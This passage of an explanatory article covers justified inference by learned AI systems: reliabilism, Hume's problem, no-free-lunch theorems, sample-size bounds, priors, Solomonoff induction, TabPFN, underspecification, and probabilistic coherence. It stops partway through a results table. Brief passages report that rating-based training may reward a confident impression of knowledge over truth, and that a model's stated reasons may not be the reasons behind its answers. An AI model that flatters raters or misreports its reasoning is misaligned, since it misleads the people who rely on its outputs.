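# Standards for justified inference from limited evidence in learned AI systems

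## What it means for a learned system's conclusion to be justified

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Examples include spam filters, credit-scoring models, medical classifiers and large language models, which learn to predict text and can answer questions in ordinary prose. These systems draw conclusions that go beyond the data they start from, which are often few, noisy or one-sided, and people act on those conclusions. Philosophers have long asked when such a conclusion deserves belief, as part of epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Statisticians and computer scientists have since formalised several of their answers.

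Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 400 patients, 100 of whom had a heart condition. For a new patient, the model outputs a 0.8 probability that she has the condition. Her doctor can ask whether she has it, whether the 400 records and her test results support the conclusion that she does, and whether the model reached its figure in a way that deserves trust.

A diagnosis can be well supported and still false, because a patient may show every sign of a disease without having it. The records may also support a diagnosis that the model based on something else, such as the make of scanner on the ward with the sickest patients. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes machine learning as full of models that do exceedingly well in training and then fail in use, because the world has changed since training or because the model relied on confounding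 information, as in the scanner example.

Truth alone cannot be the standard. A program that ignores the records and diagnoses by coin toss will be right about some patients, but no doctor should act on it even then, since the coin would have landed the same way had the patient been healthy. Hila (2024) explains in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that the orthodox account takes knowledge to be justified true belief and treats the three conditions as independent, so people can have strong grounds for a false belief or arrive at a true one by guessing. Justification is fallible, and its purpose is to make truth more likely. Truth is also impractical as a standard because the doctor has to decide before anyone knows whether the diagnosis is true, so he can only go by the other two questions.

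### Evidence, credence and Hume's problem

Evidence is whatever supports or counts against a hypothesis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, this support may come in degrees. The hospital model's evidence is the 400 records and the new patient's results. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, here 0.8. An epistemic norm is a standard for judging whether the evidence supports a conclusion well enough. One such norm is not to believe both a claim and its negation. Another is calibration, which requires, for example, that about 80% of the claims given a credence of 0.8 be true.

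However good the records are, inferring anything about a new patient from them requires an assumption they do not contain. David Hume made this point in 1739, and Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones presupposes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones, which Henderson calls the uniformity principle. An argument for that principle must be either demonstrative, so that denying its conclusion would be a contradiction, or probable, meaning that it draws on experience. No demonstrative argument works, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. An argument from experience, such as that the principle has held so far, assumes the principle it is meant to establish. Hume attributed these inferences to custom, a habit of mind that reasoning neither produces nor can prevent.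 For the hospital, this means that the 400 patients are evidence about the next one only if she resembles them in the ways that matter. Machine learning has a formal counterpart to this assumption in the no-free-lunch theorem.

Some philosophers answer Hume by trying to prove only that the conclusion is probable, which the first horn of his dilemma does not rule out. Others deny that justification requires a chain of reasoning from premises to conclusion. This second answer is directly relevant to learned systems, because many of them have no such chain.

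### Two accounts of justification

Reliabilism is the best-known theory built on that denial. It holds that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman, its leading proponent, described reliability as "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false" (cited in Hila). Eyesight and memory count as reliable processes, and the believer need not know why they work. For example, a child who sees a dog is justified in believing that there is a dog, even without knowing how vision works.

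Internalism also requires that the believer have access to the reasons. In Hila's version, a belief can be knowledge only if reasons support it as premises. For example, someone who has followed the proof that there are transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets, can see why the claim holds. Accepting the claim on a mathematician's word is deferring to a reliable source, which is often sensible, but Hila ranks it lower.

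Suppose the hospital's model is right about nine in ten new patients over several years, but nobody can say how it weighs a record. A reliabilist holds that this accuracy is enough to justify the doctor in believing the model's output. An internalist will agree that the track record gives the doctor one reason to believe it, but will point out that he has no reason specific to this patient's heart.

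Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends the reliabilist verdict under the name computational reliabilism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes its slogan from an earlier paper by Durán and Jongsma: researchers may believe an AI system's results because the algorithm yields trustworthy ones most of the time. Durán argues against the view that transparency justifies belief in an output by showing the user the path through the algorithm that led to it. The tool LIME works in the spirit of that view. If a model predicts flu, LIME can show that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. Durán objects that it is circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it. The objection has force, although Durán uses "internal" to mean internal to the algorithm, while Hila uses it to mean available to the believer.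 LIME's list does give a doctor something to reason with, but he still has to know from elsewhere whether sneezing is good evidence of flu.

Durán also holds that high accuracy does not by itself justify a conclusion. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using just over 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954. Durán reads this as a success rate of about 95%, but it is the chance that the network scores a random photo from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took to rule out overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a pattern. Durán still denies that anyone may conclude from facial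 traits alone that a person is a criminal.

It is not obvious that a reliabilist can say this. If "reliable" means "usually right", and the network is usually right, its outputs ought to count as justified. Durán can reply in two ways. First, reliability is a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases. A score on one set of photos does not establish this, and he doubts that the score would hold up on a larger and more varied set. Second, an algorithm counts as reliable through what he calls reliability indicators: its technical performance, its basis in scientific practice, and its acceptance by a community competent to reject it. People trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics. But then somebody has to know the optics, so the community behind the instrument must have the reasons, even if the individual user does not. Hila starts from the opposing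 side and reaches a similar view. Commuters trust bridges and engineers trust their equations without checking them, and this works because someone else has examined the grounds.

Hila reaches different conclusions about language models under the two standards. They approximate the reliabilist standard, since they pass on fairly dependably what people have already established. But they fail the internalist standard because they have no access to the reasons why their information is well founded and cannot evaluate evidence for themselves. Hila adds that hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that such models sometimes produce, make them less dependable even at passing on information. There is also a social concern that people who accept correct answers from a model without understanding them will have fewer justified beliefs, and that a society of such people will lose the ability to check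 the answers.

The two halves of that verdict have different kinds of support. A model's reliability can be measured, and it can differ between topics such as European capitals and rare drug interactions. The internalist half comes from a description of how the models learn, and some experiments count against its strongest form. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reviews work in which models could partly estimate what they know. In one of these studies, Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activations and found that the model's reports about its own state changed accordingly, but only to a limited extent and very unreliably. Language models also give reasons when asked, but these may not be the reasons that produced the answer. On this evidence, models seem to have a little access to their internal states, though not enough to depend on.

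*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that computational reliabilism cannot, at present, resolve disagreements between the doctor and the model. It considers the simple rule that reliabilism seems to offer, which is to follow whichever is right more often. Part of the difficulty is that the doctor needs to know which is more reliable on patients like this one, and of 400 records perhaps five are like hers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes the doctor in the process being judged, and treats complementarity, the capacity of a human-AI team to do better than either alone, as one more reliability indicator. The patient cannot do any of this checking herself. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* puts the burden of showing reliability on developers and on the authorities that use the model,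 because this requires statistical and computational expertise that people subject to its decisions cannot reasonably be expected to have.

### Whether the norms apply to models at all

The discussion so far has been about whether a person is justified in accepting a model's output. Whether a model can itself meet or violate an epistemic norm is a further question. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) begin *Are Language Models Rational?* by distinguishing the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because no standard of rationality applies to it.

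A norm on beliefs can apply to a model only if the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a language model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states is a belief. They hold that beliefs are distinguished by having truth as their standard of correctness. A man who falsely believes that he is a head chef has made a mistake, but a man who only imagines it has not. A model fresh from pre-training, the stage at which it only learns to predict text, has no beliefs by this standard and is therefore arational. Its states are good or bad according to how well they help with prediction. It may have built up an internal model of the world, but a falsehood there is not a defect so long as the predictions come out right.

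If developers fine-tune the model on human ratings that reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of the function of its internal states, which can then become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues allow the same for a model whose states respond to perception, such as input from a camera, and for one whose makers chose its training text for being true. A corpus that merely happens to be mostly true would not be enough, because it would not give the states that function.

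Once truth is the aim, coherence comes with it, because a claim and its negation cannot both be true and a model that believes both is certain to be wrong once. To extend this to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a credence for the model, and they construct one from the probabilities it assigns to its next words. Put the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of every way of assenting (call the sum a) and of every way of dissenting (d), and set

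cr(p) = a / (a + d).

If a model gives probability 0.54 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.06 to "no" and its equivalents, and the remaining 0.40 to evasions, its credence in p is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. These credences should obey the laws of probability, so cr(p) and cr(not p) should sum to 1. The argument for this norm is that a model that violates it is less accurate than it could be. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Whichever is true, its squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while a model with credence 0.5 in each would have a lower total of 0.50. James Joyce proved a general result in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, meaning one that breaks the laws of probability, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however the world turns out.

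The weak point is the condition about fine-tuning. Hofweber and colleagues themselves worry that human raters reward what they believe to be true. DeVilling (2025) argues more harshly in *The Polite Liar* that raters prefer confident, complete answers to hedged ones, so the training rewards the impression of knowledge. If this is true of a given model, its states aim at approval and the argument does not apply to it. Whether coherence norms apply to a model then depends on details of its training that outsiders seldom know. The definition of credence is also limited because it captures what a model reveals when asked, so it would misdescribe a model that answered contrary to what it believed.

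It is also hard to tell whether a model is violating a norm of coherence or following a different norm. A fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may be violating the norm, or it may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in its training text. To distinguish the two, researchers have to train a model from scratch on text whose consistency they control. Hofweber and colleagues report that in a companion experiment of this sort, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its data. They interpret this as largely supporting the idea that the norms apply to some extent.

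They do not propose norms for changing one's mind. They write that human evidence comes from perception or from what other people communicate, and that it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. Editing its weights changes it from outside. But they seem to overlook the prompt. When the doctor types in a new lab result, he is telling the model something, and its answer should change accordingly.

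Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject the whole approach. They describe text generation as a random walk over a graph of words, in which each step follows learned probabilities and nothing distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They compare human judgment with this process at seven stages, from perception to the weighing of values, and find that the two differ at every stage. They conclude that a language model has no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and users feel that they know something without having judged it. The condition persists even when the answers are accurate or calibrated, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation.

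Part of this is an empirical claim, and later evidence counts against it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single inferred belief predicts what a model does next. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that such predictions generally work better the more capable the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept that describing models this way is useful for prediction and still deny that anything in the machine deserves to be called a belief. But the finding makes it hard to maintain that there is "no mechanism at all" without saying what more a mechanism would have to do.

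Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, share the worry about fluent answers but criticize the comparison behind it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has instruments, colleagues and institutions with a model cut off from the people who prompt and check it, and much of the contrast comes from that choice. People on their own are often badly calibrated too, and written records, replication and hostile reviewers make up for it. Astronomy depends on telescopes even though a telescope does not perceive anything. So a device's lack of beliefs does not settle whether the practice that relies on it produces knowledge.

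A simpler reply, proposed by DeVilling, is to judge a model's outputs by how they function and set aside its inner life. If a chatbot has no access to shipping data but says a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, its assertion is unjustified regardless of what happened inside it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that people already assess maps and written inscriptions for correctness without supposing that a map has intentions. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that whether the policies governing models' outputs should be explicit and principled does not depend on whether models are "really" epistemic agents. Most of the norms still apply when outputs are judged this way. For example, if a model asserts a claim to one doctor and its negation to another, it has misinformed one of them, which is reason enough to want its outputs to be coherent.

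The functional reply leaves out who is accountable for the claim. Leighton distinguishes responsiveness to norms, which language models show when they adjust to a correction, from ownership of norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one to account. *Asymmetric Communication* similarly argues that a system might report reliably on its own states without those reports counting as commitments open to challenge. If the hospital's model misjudges the new patient, the developers can retrain it and the hospital can withdraw it, and they, rather than the model, owe her an explanation.

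## What a system must assume before data can support a conclusion

Hume's argument has a mathematical counterpart in supervised learning, in which a program receives examples with the right answers and has to label new cases. The computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved it in the 1990s, in results known as no-free-lunch theorems.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds, found none of them tasty, and must now predict the other two. Those two can be labelled in four ways, all of which fit the six tastings.

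A learner that extends the pattern predicts that neither kind is tasty. Of the four possible labellings, it makes no mistakes under one, one mistake under two and two mistakes under the last, so its average error rate is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 1/2. A learner that predicts two tasty bowls because the first six were bad gets the same four error rates in a different order, as does every other learner. In general, if some cases remain unseen and every labelling of them counts equally, all learning algorithms have an expected error of 1/2 on yes-or-no questions about those cases.

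Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". If so, cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method did best on data held back from training, would be no better justified than choosing whichever did worst.

This conclusion depends on counting every labelling equally, as if a coin toss had settled each label. Six tastings then carry no information about the seventh bowl, so all learners tie. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that learning is impossible in such a universe. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reasonably reply that he has not justified his own weighting, or even the idea that the world has a probability distribution over learning problems.

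A weaker claim holds without any weighting. Every algorithm that goes from data alone to a conclusion does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. The algorithm's inductive assumptions, usually called its "inductive bias", determine which situations these are. An algorithm without such assumptions would have no reason to prefer one of the four labellings to another.

### Justification relative to a model

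Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms never claimed to work from data alone. They take a second input, a model or hypothesis class, which is the set of rules that the algorithm may choose from. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the rule in the set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If the set H contains |H| rules and the n examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

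√(ln|H| / 2n).

With 1,000 rules and the hospital's 400 records, this comes to about 0.09. If the best of the thousand rules is wrong for 10% of patients, the chosen rule will on average be wrong for at most about 19%. By the same argument, an algorithm that picks the rule with the *most* training mistakes approaches the worst rule in the set as the number of records grows. So for the same set of rules, picking the one with the fewest training mistakes is better than picking the one with the most, and the proof does not require the world to be generally favorable to learning.

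The hospital needs at least one good rule among its thousand candidates. If all of them are useless, the guarantee is only that the chosen rule will be nearly as good as the best of them. The hospital also needs its future patients to come from the same source as the patients in its records. Both are claims about the world, and Hume would ask what they are based on.

Here Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, as Hume supposed when he based all induction on the uniformity of nature. A cardiologist can defend the use of blood pressure as an input by citing physiology, without showing that nature is uniform. The physiology, however, rests on earlier observations and further assumptions, so the local view replaces Hume's circle with a regress. Sterkenburg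 and Grünwald concede this, but add that the regress soon leads out of machine learning, to assumptions that people reached by other means. The developer cannot escape the regress by automating the check on assumptions, either. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that any procedure for deciding whether a set of assumptions is adequate works from a finite specification of what to check, and that this specification is itself an assumption.

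The reply therefore defeats the claim that all algorithms are equally unjustified, but it does not solve Hume's problem. It is still useful because it identifies what the doctor and the developer should argue about. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that the guarantees for methods that favour simpler rules are also relative to a model chosen beforehand. The reply is weakest for deep neural networks, where Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that method and model are hard to separate. Nobody can write out the set of rules available to a large language model, let alone defend it.

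### How many examples are enough

Once somebody has fixed a set of rules, "enough data" has an exact meaning. Take a learner that returns a rule consistent with its data, meaning one that gets all m training examples right. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since the set holds |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough that

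m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For |H| = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is (6.91 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 198.1, so the learner needs 199 examples. In at least 95% of samples of that size, every rule that fits all the examples is wrong on at most 5% of new cases.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a million rules need just 337 examples. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 1,048,576 kinds of patient, and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 rules for diagnosing them. If the developer excludes none of these rules, the bound requires about 14.5 million examples, roughly fourteen for every possible kind of patient. As in the oatmeal problem, a learner that considers every labelling possible can record the cases it meets but has no basis for drawing conclusions about others.

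The figure of 199 is also optimistic for medicine, because two patients with identical test results may differ in whether they are ill, in which case no rule fits every record. The developer must then use the square-root bound, and needs 1,382 examples to get, on average, within five percentage points of the best rule. The count of 1,000 must also include every rule the developer was prepared to consider. If the developer looks at the records, dislikes the result and tries another thousand rules, the count becomes 2,000.

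### What the prior contributes

The Bayesian version starts from a prior and gives how strongly a particular body of data supports a conclusion, rather than setting a threshold. For example, if a new treatment has worked in 3 patients out of 3, the probability that it will work in the next patient depends on both that result and the prior.

A common choice of prior over the unknown success rate is the Beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b. After s successes in n trials, the probability of success in the next trial is

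(a + s) / (a + b + n).

The prior thus has the same effect as having already observed a successes and b failures. The table compares two such priors with a third that makes every sequence of successes and failures equally probable.

| Prior | After 3 successes in 3 | After 300 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1): every success rate equally likely | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| Beta(10,10): success rate probably near one half | 0.57 | 0.97 |
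| Every sequence equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A doctor who has seen many promising treatments turn out no better than a coin toss might well start from a Beta(10,10) prior. If a colleague starts from Beta(1,1), their estimates will differ by 0.23 after three patients, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. After 300 patients the gap is 0.03. Enough evidence can make up for a difference in assumptions, but three patients provide too little.

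The bottom row is the weighting that Wolpert used. Under it, the probability of success on the next trial is still 50% after 300 successes in a row, and no amount of further data will change it. George Boole noticed in 1854 that a prior of this kind makes past experience irrelevant. The top and bottom rows both treat possibilities equally, but the top row spreads probability evenly over success rates and the bottom row spreads it evenly over sequences, so "assume nothing in particular" does not pick out a single prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the standard theory requires a non-uniform prior but gives no guidance on which one, in effect leaving the choice to human design.

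### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior intended for every problem. It treats the data as a string of 0s and 1s and uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Coin flips determine the machine's program, and the prior probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string. A particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ) of being chosen, so a 10-bit program adds about a thousand times as much to the probability of a string it produces as a 20-bit program would. To predict the next bit, one compares the probabilities of the string followed by 0 and the string followed by 1.

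The prior is attractive because it limits how much worse its forecasts can be than those of any computable predictor. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the prior works as a mixture that gives some positive weight to every such predictor. A forecast's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a predictor has weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most −log w, on any sequence of any length. For a weight of 2^(−20), the total excess is at most 20 bits.

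No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions, for a reason that goes back to an argument Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Given any computable prediction method, a program can run it at each step and output a bit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. The method never learns the resulting sequence, because it never gives the next bit a probability above one half, yet another program predicts the sequence perfectly. Solomonoff's predictor escapes this argument only because it is not computable. Cutting its calculation off after a fixed number of steps would make it computable, but Putnam's argument would then apply, so the shortened version could not learn every computable sequence.

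The prior also depends on the machine. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, and a string that has a short program on one may require a long program on another. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, for which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, for which the reverse is true. Nothing in the framework requires predicting another 0 after a run of zeros.

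Rathmanner and Hutter, who defend Solomonoff's approach in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), accept that for any short string and any continuation, someone can choose a machine that predicts that continuation. They answer that the choice matters less as the string grows, and that one can lengthen a short string by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it. The first answer does not help someone with data from only three patients. The second might, but the assumptions are then in the knowledge one chose to add. Sterkenburg reports Neth's further point that anyone who uses approximations to deal with uncomputability cannot rely on the convergence defence, since two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions.

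Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate the universal prior amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible". He thinks developers would do better to accept that every usable method makes restrictive assumptions and to work out what theirs are. This seems right, at least where data are scarce.

### Where the assumptions sit in real systems

Some assumptions come with a system's architecture. Mingard and colleagues, whose 2025 work Sterkenburg discusses, gave a simple neural network random weights and looked at which function it computed. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm, came up far more often than complicated ones. So the network favours simple functions before any training. This may help explain why such networks generalise well, if real data are simple in the same sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's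 razor* (2026) warns against treating such a preference as an instance of a general principle of good reasoning. The preference is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and it still needs its own justification.

The choice of training data brings other assumptions, whether the data are one hospital's records or the text developers select for a language model.

The assumptions are easiest to find in prior-data fitted networks, which predict from small tables such as the hospital's 400 rows. The developers of TabPFN, the best known of these networks, write a program that generates artificial datasets, largely from structural causal models, in which each variable depends on some of the others through a random function plus noise. The network is given some rows of an artificial table with their labels and predicts the labels of the remaining rows, and training adjusts its weights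 to reduce the error. *TabClustPFN* (2026) gives the number of these practice datasets as about 130 million. A user then supplies a real table as context, like a prompt to a language model, and the network predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

Training of this kind pushes the network towards a particular Bayesian answer. It approximates

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

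where D is the user's table, x the new case, y its label and θ one of the processes that could have generated the data. The prediction is an average over all such processes, weighted by how probable each is given the table. How probable each was beforehand depends on the generating program, which is why *Survival In-Context* (2026) calls the prior the central modelling assumption of such a network. A hospital that uses one gets much of its inductive assumption from a program written without reference to its patients.

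A prior-data fitted network may compute the Bayesian answer badly, or it may compute it well from a prior that does not fit the world. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) measured the first kind of error in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* They trained a network on realistic artificial tables whose labels came from a small neural network with random weights, which was simple enough for a slow sampling method to closely approximate the correct answer. The trained network came very close to that answer, and the remaining gap appeared mostly at table sizes that had been rare in training. They also give a formula for the error due to a wrong prior, but note that measuring its terms remains an open problem. When real tables are of a kind that the generator of the artificial tables could never produce, there is no correct Bayesian answer to compare the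 network with.

Prior Labs released the latest version, *TabPFN-3.5*, in September 2026. It accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 1,000 rows and 100 columns in the first version. Prior Labs ranks it first on seven benchmarks, but ran those evaluations itself. *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) presents a harder test, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets. It includes grouped tests, which use cases from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country, and temporal tests, which use cases from a later period. TabPFN-2.6 and similar networks led on small tables with randomly chosen test cases, but lost to conventional methods on grouped or very large data. This team also has ties to Prior Labs, so its unfavourable findings are more credible than its favourable ones.

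Prior Labs then changed the generator to produce more tables in which the test rows belong to a different group from the training rows. The company reports that version 3.5 matches the best conventional methods on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional neural networks still perform best on grouped data when larger tables are included. The same release also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes each cell, so the results cannot be attributed to the new prior alone. The evaluation also let the network use the group labels on some datasets, and Prior Labs says that its procedure differs slightly from the benchmark's.

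There is less evidence from other developers. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026), which presents a competing network, reports an Elo rating (the scale used to rank chess players) of 1166 for TabPFN-3 on BeyondArena, higher than its own model's. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies version 3.5 to one area of chemistry, which can show whether the prior suits that kind of table but not whether it suits medical records.

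### When the data leave several models standing

In the oatmeal example, four labellings fitted everything the learner had tasted. Large models are often in the same position, even after testing on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

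Suppose the hospital's training procedure can produce a model that relies on a blood test or one that relies on the make of scanner, and each correctly classifies 90% of held-out patients. A second hospital owns only the make that the scanner model associates with healthy people, so that model will classify every patient there as healthy. If a quarter of those patients are ill, the model will be 75% accurate but miss every case of the disease.

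This differs from overfitting, which a held-out test would reveal. More records from the first hospital would not help much, since both models fit those records equally well. The sample bound could hold for both, because it covers only new patients from the same source. Choosing between the models requires either a reason to distrust the scanner as a sign of illness or data in which the scanner does not predict illness.

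Comparing retrained models can reveal some unreliable predictions. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks with identical settings but different random starting points and artificial data, and found that their predictions on real tables still disagreed even when the networks were larger. Averaging the networks improved the predictions. But disagreement doesn't reveal an error that all the networks share. If every retrained hospital model relies on the scanner, the models will agree and all be wrong at the second hospital.

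### What a developer could disclose

Some of this would take little work to report. A developer could say where the training cases came from, which future cases the model is meant for, and why the two should resemble each other. These answers should determine the choice of test. *Beyond IID* describes two analysts with the same bank transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds, so she can fairly test her model on a random sample of the transactions. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so he has to test on transactions later than those he trained on, because a random sample would make his model look better than it is. A buyer who doesn't know which of these tests produced an accuracy figure can learn little from it.

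A developer could also report how much the results vary when the model is retrained from a different random start, particularly for groups absent from the training data, and how many other models the developer tried before this one. If the model uses an explicit prior, the developer could publish it and show how much the conclusion changes under another reasonable prior. For the treatment that worked three times out of three, "0.80, or 0.57 for someone who expects most treatments to fail" is more informative than either number alone.

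The assumptions of prior-data fitted networks should be easy to inspect, because their prior is a program for generating artificial tables that others could run and criticise. In its report on TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs describes its changes to the generator in one paragraph, refers readers to the previous version for the rest, and withholds the implementation details of its two most capable commercial variants. The report describes the artificial tables as "more realistic", but a hospital would need to see the tables or the program to judge whether they resemble its patient data.

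## Coherent probabilities and how evidence should change them

Once a system has a prior, probability theory requires it to keep its credences at any one time consistent with each other and to update them on new evidence by a definite rule.

### The axioms and the arguments for them

The axioms of probability can be read as three norms for credences. No credence may be below 0. A claim that is bound to be true, such as "she has the condition or she does not", must have credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate credences. It follows that the credences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1, and that no claim may have a higher credence than anything it implies.

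Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended these norms between the wars with an argument about betting. In this argument, having a credence of 0.7 in a claim means being willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the claim is true. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system with credence 0.7 in "the claim is supported" and 0.6 in "the claim is not supported". The system would pay $1.30 for the two tickets, exactly one of which pays out, so it would lose 30 cents whether or not the claim is supported. If the two credences sum to less than 1, a bookmaker can guarantee the system a loss by buying the tickets from it instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and only incoherent credences are open to one.

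A diagnostic model's incoherent probabilities can cause harm even if nobody bets on them, because software often acts on a model's probabilities. A program that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 would accept both statements in the example, so its next action would depend on which one somebody happened to ask about.

The other main argument, accuracy dominance, rests on Joyce's theorem that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever the truth is. Suppose exactly one of three labels applies to a text, and a system has credence 0.38 in each, for a total of 1.14. Whichever label is right, its squared errors add up to 0.62² + 2 × 0.38², or 0.673. Subtracting a third of the 0.14 surplus from each credence leaves 1/3 for each label and reduces the total error to 0.667. With three labels, this correction always reduces the error by a third of the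 square of the surplus. The three possible truths, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), all lie in the plane of triples that sum to 1, and the correction moves the credences onto that plane at a right angle, so by Pythagoras it brings them closer to all three.

This depends on measuring error by squares. If error is absolute distance, three credences of 0 have a total error of 1 whichever label is right, while three credences of 1/3 have a total error of 1.33, so the incoherent credences have the lower error. Defenders answer that absolute distance is a bad measure because it rewards misreporting. A forecaster who is 60% sure of something would minimise the expected distance by announcing 100%. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimise their expected error by reporting their actual credence.

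### Bayes' rule

Suppose a doctor's credence that a patient has a heart condition is 0.30, and a test comes back positive. The test is positive for 80% of people with the condition and 20% of people without it. The ratio of these two figures, 4, is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to multiply the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 1.71, which correspond to a probability of 1.71/2.71, or 0.63. A positive result adds log 4 to the log odds, whatever the doctor's prior. A finding that is equally common among people with and without the condition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability.

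The betting argument also applies to this rule. If a bookmaker knows in advance that the doctor will move to a figure other than 0.63 after a positive result, he can offer bets before and after the test that together guarantee the doctor a loss.

The rule also implies that nobody can expect new evidence to raise or lower their credence on average. The test will be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 0.38. The doctor's credence will be 0.63 if the test is positive and 0.10 if it is negative. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.30, which is her current credence. If she expected the test to raise her credence on average, her credence should already be higher. A sequence of credences with this property is called a martingale.

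### Testing a model against the axioms

Li and colleagues tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. Developers and benchmarks had mostly measured its accuracy and calibration, and neither measure shows whether the answers to related questions agree.

The test used 160 items. In 100 of them, the model classified the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. In the other 60, it read passages from a medical paper without the conclusion and said whether the answer to the paper's research question was yes, no or inconclusive. For each of an item's three labels, the researchers asked the model whether that label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once which label applied. The axioms fix how the ten answers must relate,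 so the researchers could check the answers for consistency without knowing the correct label.

For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights. They obtained its probabilities in two ways, by measuring how likely its next word was to be "yes" rather than "no" and by having it write out a probability. The table covers the 480 pairs of questions of the form "is it X?" and "is it not X?".

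| System | Average distance of the two probabilities from summing to 1 | Pairs with "no" to both | Pairs with "yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
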